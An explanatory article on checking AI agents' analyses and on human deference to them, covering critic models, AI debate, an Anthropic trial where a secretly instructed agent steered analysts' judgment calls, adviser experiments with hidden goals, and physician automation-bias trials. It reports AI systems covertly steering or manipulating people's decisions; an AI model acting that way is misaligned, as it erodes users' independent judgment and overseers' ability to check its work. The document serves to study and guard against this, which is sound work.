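The agent was following instructions, so this doesn't show that it would slant a verdict unprompted. When the prompt only described the agent as a researcher who believed the hypothesis, supportive verdicts rose from two to five for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex, which is within the range of chance. But someone who reads only the final report may not know what the agent was asked for. The manager should therefore set the rule before the agent sees the data, read the estimates before the verdict, and run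 the request again with the opposite hypothesis. If the agent finds support for both "the competitor caused the fall" and "the competitor did not cause the fall", its verdicts reflect the request.

### Asking what would refute the claim

To check for a wrong mechanism, Eulig proposes that a reviewer use the agent's explanation to predict the result in a setting the agent did not use to support it, then compare that prediction with existing or new data from the setting. The agent that said electron light always spreads more had predicted a result at 20 meters that its own table already contradicted. This check caught four of the seven wrong mechanisms. Catching the other three required someone who already knew a good measure and could recalculate it. Eulig designed both checks after classifying the runs, so their success on these seven cases doesn't predict how many future errors they would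 catch.

The manager can ask the agent, "What would you expect to see in the records if you were wrong?" A useful reply might be that customers who left would live no closer to the new shop than those who stayed. If the agent can't name any such observation, its explanation would fit any records and doesn't help the manager predict what a price cut would do.

Eulig describes the check as one-sided, because it can rule out a mechanism but cannot confirm one. That is correct as a matter of logic, but a successful prediction can still be strong evidence if it would probably have failed under the rival explanations. Suppose that departing customers would live closer to the new shop with a probability of 90 percent if the competitor caused the fall, and 30 percent if something else did. Starting from the two sellers' estimate of 40 percent, a successful prediction raises the probability to

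(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3) ≈ 0.67

and a failed one lowers it to about 9 percent. The regional manager's threshold for cutting prices was 33 percent and the shop owner's was 57 percent, so after this test both should make the same decision, whichever way it comes out.

### Critics and debates

All of these tests take time, but a second AI system can do some of the work by looking for faults in the first one's argument. Yeadon and colleagues tested how well this works by having eight models read the 237 physics solutions, without an answer key, and report whether each contained an error. About 55 percent of the solutions were sound. The last two columns of the table show how much a reader could rely on the verdicts from four of these models, given that share.

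| Critic | Flawed solutions flagged | Sound solutions passed | Chance a passed solution is sound | Chance a flagged solution is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 68% | 38% | 59% | 47% |
| Grok 4.3 | 43% | 84% | 64% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 82% | 81% | 78% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73% | 96% | 81% | 94% |

An objection from Claude Fable 5 deserves serious attention, but one from Qwen3-32B has almost no value. Even a solution that the best critics pass has about a one in five chance of being flawed. The critics did worst on solutions with a right answer and an error in the reasoning, which is where the manager needs them most. On average, they caught only about half of these.

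Critics are easily swayed when they are told which answer is correct. The researchers gave seven critics flawed solutions and told them that each solution's wrong answer was known to be correct. Claude Fable 5 flagged 19 percent of these solutions, compared with 83 percent when it was given no answer, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 84 to 27 percent. When the researchers instead showed the critics sound solutions that disagreed with a wrong answer labeled as correct, flagging rose by 58 percentage points, and 83 percent of the new, mistaken objections pointed to a specific step in the middle of the reasoning. The manager should therefore not tell a critic which explanation head office believes, and should check the step it objects to before accepting the objection.

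In AI debate, two systems argue against each other so that each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Yeadon and colleagues used a form of it to help build their answer key. Claude Opus 4.8 marked the errors in each solution, GPT-5.5 challenged the marking, and Claude replied. Claude then saw a separate marking by GPT-5.5 and gave a final verdict, which agreed with physicists on whether a solution contained an error 79 percent of the time. In a small pilot on other solutions, pairs of physicists agreed 86 percent of the time. The debate's result is respectable, but the study did not compare it with one model working alone, so we don't know whether the arguing itself helped.

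A second system helps most when its errors are unrelated to the first one's. Suppose a critic misses 27 percent of flawed arguments, as Claude Fable 5 did. Two such critics with unrelated errors would both miss 0.27², or about 7 percent. If half of the arguments each critic misses are missed by every model, two critics will both miss about 16 percent, and adding more critics can't bring that below 13.5 percent.

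Models share errors. Kelly and colleagues found that, in question groups where at least three of the 18 models failed, the hardest variant accounted for an average of 61 percent of the failures. They would expect 43 percent if each model's failures fell on a random variant. Using models from different companies reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

Eulig adds that critics and debaters work from the stated reasoning, so they can endorse a coherent but wrong argument, and recommends also checking the argument against data. For northern sales, the critic would need something the agent did not have, such as the delivery logs or the head office ledger. A critic with the ledger could find the two moved accounts, which debaters would never find using only the original spreadsheet.

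## Keeping the decision maker's judgment independent

A critic with the head office ledger can show that the agent missed two accounts. Other parts of the sales analysis can't be settled this way because they are judgment calls, where more than one option is defensible on the evidence. For example, an analyst can measure the northern decline in pounds or in units sold, compare it with last year or with the other regions, and count every northern shop or only those near the competitor.

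Deference means adopting the system's answer instead of forming one's own judgment. Researchers have mostly studied it by giving people a wrong answer from a machine and counting how many accept it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output without the scrutiny it needs, and experts have it too. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled readers missed more of the difficult cancers when they used the software.

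### A different test for judgment calls

Counting accepted errors works only where there is a right answer. In a judgment call, a reviewer looking for mistakes will approve either option. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, had an AI analyst estimate effects from survey data. The analyst reported effects for individuals on every run when it worked in the programming language R, but effects for the population when it worked in Python. Neither choice is wrong, but each seems to have come from the language's popular software libraries rather than from the research question. In another of Nesta's analyses, modeling choices changed the main estimate by up to 100 percent.

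To measure deference on such choices, a researcher can vary the agent's preference at random and see whether people's decisions follow it. If A and B are the two options,

flip rate = P(person picks A | agent favors A) − P(person picks A | agent favors B)

A flip rate of 0 means the agent's preference made no difference, and a rate of 1 means the preference determined every decision. Measuring the rate doesn't require knowing which option is better.

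### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin ran such a trial at Anthropic and published it as *Who's Aligned to Whom?* in October 2026. According to Anthropic's summary, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), they wanted to test the assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter.

The Chinese news article *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (凤凰网, 2026) describes an experiment in which fifty professional analysts, all of whom had passed a test on causal inference, worked for a fictional farming cooperative. About 40 percent of the cooperative's members had signed up for a paid advisory service. The board wanted to know whether to subsidize the service for everyone or discontinue it, and would keep it only if it raised farm productivity by about 3 to 4 percent. The board had not defined productivity.

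Each analyst used Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, and had to make four judgment calls and then give a recommendation. For each of these five decisions, a coin flip that the analysts did not know about determined which of two options the agent would favor. Hidden instructions told the agent to treat that option as its own view, raise it at the right moment and make the best honest case for it. The agent was not allowed to invent data or hide unfavorable results, and it could change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

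| Judgment call | Options | Choices that matched the agent's |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weight of each farm | All farms equal, or larger producers count for more | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Changes over time in enrolled and other farms, or levels with statistical adjustment | 82% |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms, or the full membership | 81% |

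Overall, the analysts' choices matched the agent's 86 percent of the time, when chance would give 50 percent. The flip rate was 72 percentage points (95 percent interval 60 to 83). The two figures are closely related. If the agent decides a share f of the choices and people make the rest without regard to it, half of the rest will match by luck, so

f + (1 − f)/2 = 0.86, which gives f = 0.72

In 38 cases, an analyst stated a preference before the agent did. Analysts switched 60 percent of the time when the agent then disagreed and 6 percent of the time when it agreed. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan, then asked Claude to carry it out. Claude wrote the code and argued for a different option on two decisions, and the analyst accepted its recommendation.

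Changing one's mind after hearing a good argument is normally a sign of sound judgment, but a strong case for one option is poor evidence that it's the better one if an equally strong case for the other could have been made but wasn't. Most of the analysts would have accepted a good argument for the opposite choice if the coin had landed the other way. Herdağdelen and colleagues don't claim to know whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along.

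### From four small choices to one recommendation

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When the agent favored subsidizing the service, 54 percent of the analysts recommended the subsidy, compared with 36 percent when the agent opposed it. Herdağdelen and colleagues put the effect at 17 percentage points, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.069).

The analysts appear to have had little control over the recommendation, the decision that mattered most. Each of the four earlier choices could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points, and the board's threshold was only 3 to 4 percent. By the time an analyst reached the recommendation, the estimate was usually clearly above or below the threshold, which left little to decide. Among analysts who recommended either subsidizing or discontinuing the service, the agent's four coin flips alone predicted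 82 percent of the recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common one. This analysis was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the flip rate, but the arithmetic of the task makes the result easy to believe.

A manager who delegates the analysis to an AI agent and keeps only the final decision may still let the agent largely determine that decision. For example, if the agent is analyzing a fall in sales and counts only the shops near a competitor, the fall will look large and local, and a price cut will look like the obvious response.

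### What the analysts remembered

After the task, the analysts answered a questionnaire about why they had chosen each option over the alternative, without access to their conversations with the agent. They remembered most of their choices accurately, but 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, some almost word for word, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. Fifty-two percent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

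The low figure for mentioning the agent is less damning than it sounds, because the questionnaire asked for reasons, and an analyst who accepts an argument can give it as a reason without saying who thought of it. The harder problem is that readers couldn't tell from the answers whether an analyst had weighed both options or heard about only one. Confidence ratings didn't help either. On a scale from 0 (a coin flip) to 100 (willing to stake one's professional reputation), analysts who followed the agent on all four choices averaged 71, and the others averaged 73.

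People were bad at recognizing such influence on their judgment long before AI agents existed. The Transmitter also describes an experiment in which researchers gave real estate agents listings with manipulated asking prices. Their valuations shifted as much as those of undergraduates. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while most of the real estate agents denied it and credited their professional judgment.

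People can find an AI adviser helpful even when it steers them toward a worse choice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports on an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated options for everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, before and after consulting an AI adviser. Advisers with a hidden goal of promoting a worse option made the odds of preferring a worse option five to eight times as high. In the financial decisions, 79 to 87 percent of people still called these advisers helpful, compared with 97.5 percent for the neutral adviser.

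Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI does not fully measure its influence. That seems right. A company that wants to know how much its agents are deciding will have to compare the choices people make when given different advice.

### How far the result carries over

The German site KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) lists the trial's main limits. The agent had instructions to take a side, and the trial used only one task, with synthetic data. The analysts knew the statistical methods but not the subject, whereas an agricultural economist might have had a firm view about yield per hectare. Nearly a third of the analysts had worked in analysis for two years or less. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

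The instruction to take a side probably raised the flip rate, since an agent without it might have described both options. But even without an assigned side, the agent chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs. In ordinary use, every analyst who consults it is therefore likely to hear the case for the same options. A shared preference pushes results across a profession in one direction instead of canceling out as random preferences would.

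Analysts who work independently can still be biased. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) cites a reanalysis of the study, described earlier, in which many teams examined the same data on immigration and social policy. The human researchers' attitudes to immigration strongly affected their estimates, through choices such as which survey years to include. Coding agents instructed to hold an anti-immigration view did not change their analyses in the same way, and their average estimates hardly moved. Independent judgment is still useful because different people lean in different directions, so someone who compares their results can see that the answer depends on these choices.

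### Serious flaws with and without the agent

Other results from the trial favored the agent. Reviewers who did not know which analysts had used it found flaws serious enough to invalidate the result in the work of 3 of the 50 analysts who used the agent (6 percent) and in 6 of 11 analyses done without it (55 percent). Analysts who used the agent took a median of 65 minutes, compared with 90 for those who did not.

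This comparison was not randomized. The coin flip determined which options the agent favored, but according to 凤凰网, the 11 analysts had chosen to work without AI. If the two groups had been equally prone to serious flaws, a gap this large would occur less than one time in 1,000, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Selection is more plausible, because people who turn down an AI tool may differ in experience, familiarity with current software or how much effort they wanted to put into the task. An agent that writes and checks code probably prevents some mistakes, but these figures can't show how many.

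*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) reports a less favorable result. Twenty professionals with varying experience in data science did the same hiring assessment with the same AI agent. People who handed more of the work to the agent got further through the assessment, but their solutions were more often invalid. The experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, and they completed less of the task. Participants were not assigned to delegate more or less, so this comparison also can't show that delegation caused the invalid solutions. The result is compatible with the earlier finding, because an agent could reduce errors on average but give the least benefit to people who rarely check its work.

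### Willingness to say "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether AI advice changes people's decision to answer a question or decline. Its five experiments, with 3,132 participants, used six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could always decline to answer, and some could consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers had picked questions that this model almost always got wrong.

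In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6 percent. The live model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the second experiment used stored wrong answers. The gap widened to 44 percent without AI and 3 percent with access to it.

In the other three experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. They were told this rule once at the start of the third experiment and with every question in the fourth. In the fifth, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines.

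| Experiment | Payment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In the fourth experiment, people who were not paid for accuracy got 28 percent of the questions right without AI and 11 percent with it. If the advice had only replaced "I don't know" with wrong answers, the share of correct answers would have stayed at 28 percent. So some people must have given up answers that they knew or could have worked out.

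Participants in the third experiment also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Without AI or payment, the average was 29.6, close to the 28 percent of answers that were right. With AI, it rose to 75.9 while accuracy fell to 10 percent. The scale isn't exactly a probability, but the gap with AI is large however one reads the scale.

Payment helped a little. Participants in the fourth experiment consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions when they were paid for accuracy and on 5.3 when they were not. They also declined more often and got more answers right. The researchers had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on declining, and found no sign that it did. But the paid participants still answered far too often. As with the one-point penalty described earlier, answering makes sense only above 50 percent confidence. In the fourth experiment, the average result per question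 with AI was

(0.16 − 0.76) × 10 cents = −6 cents

compared with a loss of about half a cent without AI. Declining every question would have cost nothing.

Whether it was reasonable for participants to rely on the model's wrong advice depends on what they could have known, and the experiments didn't measure that. Marcoccia and colleagues go too far when they argue that accepting the advice can't have been sensible delegation because it was wrong. The participants didn't know that the researchers had chosen questions the model would fail, and someone who has found chatbots right about films before has some reason to believe the next answer. In the paper's own checks, several leading models were frequently right about five of the six details. As the researchers acknowledge, nobody has tested whether the willingness to decline falls as far when the advice is usually right.

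The experiments show that a fluent answer can keep people from stopping to ask whether they know enough. "We don't know why northern sales fell" is a legitimate conclusion for the manager, and may be the best one until the customer survey comes back. An agent that always supplies an explanation makes that conclusion harder to reach.

### Physicians and planted errors

Knowing about the problem may not be enough to prevent it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025. The trial recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary reference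 sources. Half received the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the diagnoses, the supporting evidence and the proposed next steps. Physicians who received error-free recommendations averaged 84.9 percent, and those whose recommendations contained planted errors averaged 73.3 percent, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95 percent interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group ranked the correct diagnosis first in 90.5 percent of cases, compared with 76.1 percent for the second.

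These averages include the three cases without errors. If the planted errors did no harm in those cases, the whole loss came from the other three, where the adjusted difference would be about 28 points. By the same reasoning, physicians who were offered a flawed recommendation still put the correct diagnosis first about

2 × 76.1 − 90.5 ≈ 62

percent of the time. So they caught or ignored most of the errors, but far from all of them. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped without being sufficient.

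Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that any wrong information would lower physicians' accuracy. They are right that the trial can't show that physicians trust a machine too much, because both groups had AI recommendations and differed only in whether some of those were wrong. Testing for excess trust would require giving other physicians the same errors from a colleague or a textbook and comparing the results.

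*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) makes this kind of comparison in school grading. Education experts reviewed identical student work with a score that the researchers had deliberately made too harsh or too lenient, and they could revise that score. The researchers randomly labeled the score as coming from a person or from AI, then measured how far each expert's revised score was from an objective rating. This gap was 22 percent larger under the AI label when the original score was too harsh, but the label made no detectable difference when the score was too lenient.

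The result mostly supports the objection. If a harsh score from a person left a gap of 10 points, the same score from AI would leave 12.2, so less than a fifth of the 12.2-point gap is due to the label. Still, the label did matter for harsh scores, and Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of its effect to experts seeing the AI as more able and more responsible. This explanation is less secure because the researchers randomly assigned the labels but not the experts' beliefs about the AI.

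The objection changes the explanation of the problem more than the remedy, because a physician needs protection from wrong advice whether it comes from a colleague or an AI system. AI systems also give advice on far more cases than any colleague could, and may repeat the same error in all of them.

### Remedies that researchers have tried

*Warning people about the specific case.* *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomized trial in which 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases. They could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a colored traffic light. Each rating was the average from three language models of different families. The physicians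 who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who didn't (95 percent interval 1.4 to 13.9).

Of the remedies tested on physicians here, this nudge has the best evidence. It was more than a nudge, because the traffic light gave physicians new information about which recommendations were likely to be wrong, and so worked partly as a second opinion. The trial can't separate the light's effect from that of the benchmark figure. The researchers also planted the errors themselves, and three other models may spot planted errors more easily than errors that all models tend to make. If the models all made the same error, the light could be green, which would give the physician another reason to accept the error.

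Designers often suggest that people record their own answer before they see the system's, a technique called cognitive forcing. It did not work in one study, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (*npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026), which Neely (2026) summarizes in *A human in the loop is not a control*. Forty-eight physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI system whose accuracy the researchers lowered from 90 percent to 60, then 50, then zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 to about 58 percent. Only 12.5 percent of them volunteered that the system had got worse, and 37.5 percent said so when asked directly.

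Physicians who formed a view before seeing the AI's answer did no better overall than those who saw the answer first. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, they were right 52 percent of the time, against 65 percent for the other group. With so few physicians, the gap is weak evidence that forming a view first does harm, but there is no sign of a benefit, even where one would expect it to help most. The last block was also unusual, because the researchers had deliberately mismatched the sounds and the visual display, and a real system would rarely fail so abruptly. Over a third of the participants were still in training.

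The Anthropic trial suggests that stating a preference first may protect judgment less than hoped, because people easily abandon a view they formed quickly and without stated reasons when they read a page of fluent argument. Among analysts who had already stated a preference, the agent's disagreement still raised the rate of switching by 53 points. That is lower than the overall flip rate of 72 points, but these analysts may have been more confident to begin with.

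Writing the view down is still useful as a record. If the manager notes a preference before each analysis, they can check after a year how often the agent disagreed and how often they then switched. A manager who switches nearly every time isn't adding much independent judgment, and would not learn this from memory.

KIberblick reports that the agent's influence came from "making the case for only one option". The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. The analysts seldom made up for this, and on 39 percent of the decisions they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could present the best argument for every option, or ask for the user's view before giving their own.

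This remedy fits judgment calls better than the other two because it supplies what was missing. Their trial did not test it, however. An agent that favors one option may write a weaker case for the other, and the reader may accept whichever case comes last. The manager can reduce both problems by asking for the two arguments in separate runs and changing their order from one decision to the next. For questions that have a right answer, this approach could do harm, since a well-written case for a false explanation makes it look more plausible than it is.

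All of these remedies require effort from the user. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, complain that developers tell people to check AI output but give them almost no means of doing so. They also argue that long use of such systems erodes the skills needed for checking, and they want developers to take the needs of the person in charge as seriously as the agent's abilities. Their position paper reports no trial of its proposals, but their complaint fits the Anthropic trial, in which most analysts would have considered both options only if the agent had presented them.

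### When deference is reasonable

Deference is often the sensible choice. Nobody should redo an agent's addition, and a manager who can't read a court ruling in Danish is right to rely on a translation from a system with a good record. For a question with a right answer, what matters is which of the two is more likely to be right when they disagree. Suppose that a manager is right 60 percent of the time on a certain type of yes-or-no question, the agent is right 85 percent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, the chance that the agent is right is

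(0.85 × 0.40) / (0.85 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.60) ≈ 0.79

The manager should then defer to the agent unless there is a specific reason to trust their own answer this time. If the question concerns something the manager knows well and gets right 95 percent of the time, the same formula gives the agent only a 23 percent chance of being right, and the manager should not defer. The next section covers whether people who can override a system do so well enough to raise overall accuracy.

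This calculation is impossible for a judgment call, because neither option has a probability of being right in the sense the calculation requires. A long record of correct answers about other things is little help in deciding whether the cooperative should measure yield per hectare or per unit of cost. That depends on whether the board wants more food from its land or more profitable farms. The analysts and the agent could both argue about it, but only the board could settle it, and outside an experiment a sensible analyst would have asked the board.

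Many judgment calls matter too little to bring to the manager. The manager can identify the important ones by having the agent repeat the analysis under every combination of defensible choices. The three choices in the sales analysis (pounds or units, last year or other regions, all shops or nearby ones) give eight combinations. Suppose the manager will consider a price cut only if sales have declined by at least 5 percent. If all eight results show a decline between 7 and 13 percent, the manager can leave the choices to the agent, because none of them affects that decision. If the four results for nearby shops are above 5 percent and the four for all shops are below it, the decision depends on which shops to count, and the manager should make that choice personally.

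The manager shouldn't treat the eight results as votes. Six results above 5 percent would not make a price cut 75 percent likely to be right, since the combinations are different ways of asking the same question. As with lists of hypotheses, the agent may leave some choices out, so a colleague who hasn't seen its analysis should suggest a few.

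## Deciding who has the last word

Many organizations let an AI system advise and leave the final decision to a person. That person can catch the system's mistakes but can also overrule it when it is right, so review can raise or lower accuracy.

### When review raises accuracy

Let a be the share of the system's answers that are right. Let c be the share of its errors that the reviewer puts right, and o the share of its right answers that the reviewer replaces with wrong ones. After review, the share of right answers is

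a(1 − o) + (1 − a)c

This is higher than a only if

(1 − a) × c > a × o

The error rate times the share of errors corrected must exceed the success rate times the share of right answers overruled.

Suppose a system is right 83 percent of the time, and a reviewer corrects 30 percent of its errors and overrules 10 percent of its right answers. In 100 cases, the reviewer corrects 5.1 errors and introduces 8.3 new ones, so accuracy falls to about 80 percent. The reviewer is three times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one, but right answers are 83/17 ≈ 4.9 times as common as wrong ones. The correction rate would therefore have to be about 4.9 times the overruling rate to keep accuracy at 83 percent.

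The better the system, the harder this becomes. The table shows the share of errors a reviewer must correct to break even.

| System is right | If the reviewer overrules 2% of right answers | If the reviewer overrules 10% of right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 10% |
| 67% | 4% | 20% |
| 83% | 10% | 49% |
| 90% | 18% | 90% |
| 95% | 38% | Impossible |

A person who corrects the system also has to reach the right answer. On a yes-or-no question, rejecting a wrong answer is enough, but a physician choosing among dozens of diseases may correctly sense that the system is wrong and then pick another wrong diagnosis.

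The trial by Qazi and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, gives rough estimates of these rates for physicians. Those who received error-free recommendations failed to put the correct diagnosis first in 9.5 percent of cases, and those who received a flawed one still got it right about 62 percent of the time. If these figures stand for o and c, the ratio of c to o is 6.5. Giving such physicians the last word would improve the results of a system that is right less than about 87 percent of the time and worsen those of a more accurate one. The real break-even point is probably lower because the researchers planted the errors, whereas a system's own errors tend to fall on hard cases, where physicians are also more likely to be wrong.

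An organization can apply the test without knowing a, c or o. It can follow up every case in which a reviewer overruled the system, then count how many changes turned a wrong answer into a right one and how many did the reverse. Review raises accuracy if the first number is larger. If some errors do more harm than others, the organization should weight them by harm. In the example, if each corrected error would have done twice as much harm as each new one, the comparison becomes 10.2 to 8.3, and the review is worthwhile.

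### MAI-DxO and the hard cases

A paper in *Science* in October 2026 and a company announcement, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), describe MAI-DxO, Microsoft's system for medical diagnosis. According to 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, the system correctly diagnosed 83 percent of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Generalist physicians got 22 percent right unaided and 36 percent with textbooks and internet searches. On more typical cases from US emergency admissions, the system scored 80 percent and physicians 47 percent.

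*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the simulation. The physician or system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, such as a 29-year-old woman with a sore throat, plus swelling and bleeding around the tonsils. They can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper holds the full case file and reveals only what they ask for. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and counts it as correct if it would lead to largely the same treatment.

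MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes one language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to wasteful spending and one checks for consistency. In the 2025 version, this panel mostly saved money. Without it, OpenAI's o3 model diagnosed 78.6 percent of cases correctly, at an average of $7,850 per case in visits and tests. With the panel, it diagnosed 79.9 percent correctly at $2,397. Most of the lead over physicians therefore came from the underlying model.

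The simulation left out much of medicine, such as looking at the patient or noticing a long pause before an answer. The Gatekeeper invented a plausible result for any ordered test that the published case did not mention, because replying "not available" had hinted that the test was irrelevant. Physicians who checked 508 of the Gatekeeper's responses found none that gave away the diagnosis, but an invented result is only as informative as the Gatekeeper makes it. All the journal cases ended in a diagnosis worth publishing, so they can't be used to measure how often the system would suspect a rare disease in someone with a cold. 박 also cites an objection from the news site TechCrunch that hospitals normally give such hard cases to specialists or teams, whereas the study's physicians were generalists. Microsoft has started a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in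 Boston.

AI's lead over physicians can be much smaller. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes a separate study in which an OpenAI model reached a correct or nearly correct emergency diagnosis in 67 percent of cases, compared with 55 percent for physicians. When the model is right 67 percent of the time, a reviewer needs to correct its wrong diagnoses at only twice the rate of overruling its right ones to avoid lowering accuracy.

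These scores don't measure what happens when a physician reviews the system's diagnosis, because the physicians and the system worked separately. If physicians who are right 36 percent of the time replaced the system's diagnosis with their own whenever they disagreed, accuracy would fall from 83 to 36 percent. The same physicians could still improve accuracy if they overruled the system rarely and in the right cases. For example, if a physician overruled five diagnoses in 100, correcting three, making one correct diagnosis wrong and replacing one wrong diagnosis with another, accuracy would rise to 85 percent.

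### Who should go first

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested physicians and an AI system working together. Seventy US physicians each had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 customized by the researchers. In one group, the system gave its opinion first. In the other, the physicians wrote their own answers, pasted them into the system along with the case, and then decided whether to revise them. In both groups, the system could also set out where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, and criticize each suggested diagnosis.

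Graders scored the answers without knowing where they came from, using a 19-point scale that covered the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

| Who worked on the case | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary references | 75% |
| Physicians, with the system's opinion second | 82% |
| Physicians, with the system's opinion first | 85% |
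| The system alone | 87% |

(The paper's abstract gives 90 percent for the system alone, which appears to be the median.)

Physicians who used the system in either way did better than those who used ordinary references, but no better than the system working alone. The difference from the system alone was not statistically significant, and the researchers graded only 30 of the system's own answers. The trial therefore gives physicians a good reason to consult the system, but it doesn't show whether their involvement made its answers better or worse.

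The order made no clear difference to the overall score, but physicians who saw the system's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher (95 percent interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient.

In the group that received the second opinion, the roles were reversed and the system reviewed the physician. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, by a total of 102 points, and fell in 12, by a total of 13, so the review helped overall. Some of the gain may have come from physicians reconsidering their answers, since no group did so without AI. Kim (2026) reports in *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that clinics in Nairobi have tried a similar arrangement, in which an AI tool checks clinicians' notes.

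A second opinion is less useful if the first one has influenced it. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues checked whether the system's list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's initial ones. It did in 3 percent of cases when the system answered first, and in 48 percent when it had already seen the physician's answers, despite instructions to disregard them. The physician can easily avoid this by giving the system the case without an opinion attached and comparing the two answers afterwards.

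### Combinations of people and AI

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI systems working together did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Researchers had hoped that the combination would do better than either alone because people and AI would make different mistakes. It tended to do so when the person was better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Combinations also fell short on making decisions, and did better on creating content.

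Most of these experiments used systems far weaker than today's. The pattern still fits the review condition, since a better system leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers that a reviewer could wrongly change. It also fits later measurements. In a 2024 trial that used the same six cases as Everett and colleagues, physicians with an ordinary chatbot did no better than those without it, and worse than the chatbot alone. Everett and colleagues attribute their better result to the customized workflow. That is plausible, but nobody randomized physicians between the two trials, and those in the 2024 trial had less experience with AI. About a third of them had never used generative AI, compared with 8 percent in the later trial.

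Simple arithmetic limits what such a combination can gain. Suppose a perfect referee always picked the right answer whenever either the physician or the system had it. On the hard cases, if their errors were unrelated, the share of right answers would be

1 − 0.17 × 0.64 ≈ 0.89

So choosing correctly every time a physician and the system disagreed would add six percentage points to the system's 83 percent. The real limit is probably lower, because physicians tend to misdiagnose the same cases as the system. It could be higher if discussion between the two led to a diagnosis that neither had proposed.

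### The dispute over complementarity

In *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán collect the objections to using complementarity (doing better together than either alone) as the standard for such combinations:

- It lacks a theory of how two opinions should become one.
- Nobody can observe it at the moment of decision, because measuring it requires the right answers.
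- It is relative, so a poor forecaster and a poor system pass the test if they are slightly less poor together. An average gain can also hide a loss for one group of patients.
- It ignores how large the gain is and how much time and effort people spent to get it.

Ferrario and colleagues would keep complementarity as one piece of evidence that a way of working is reliable and weigh any gain against its cost.

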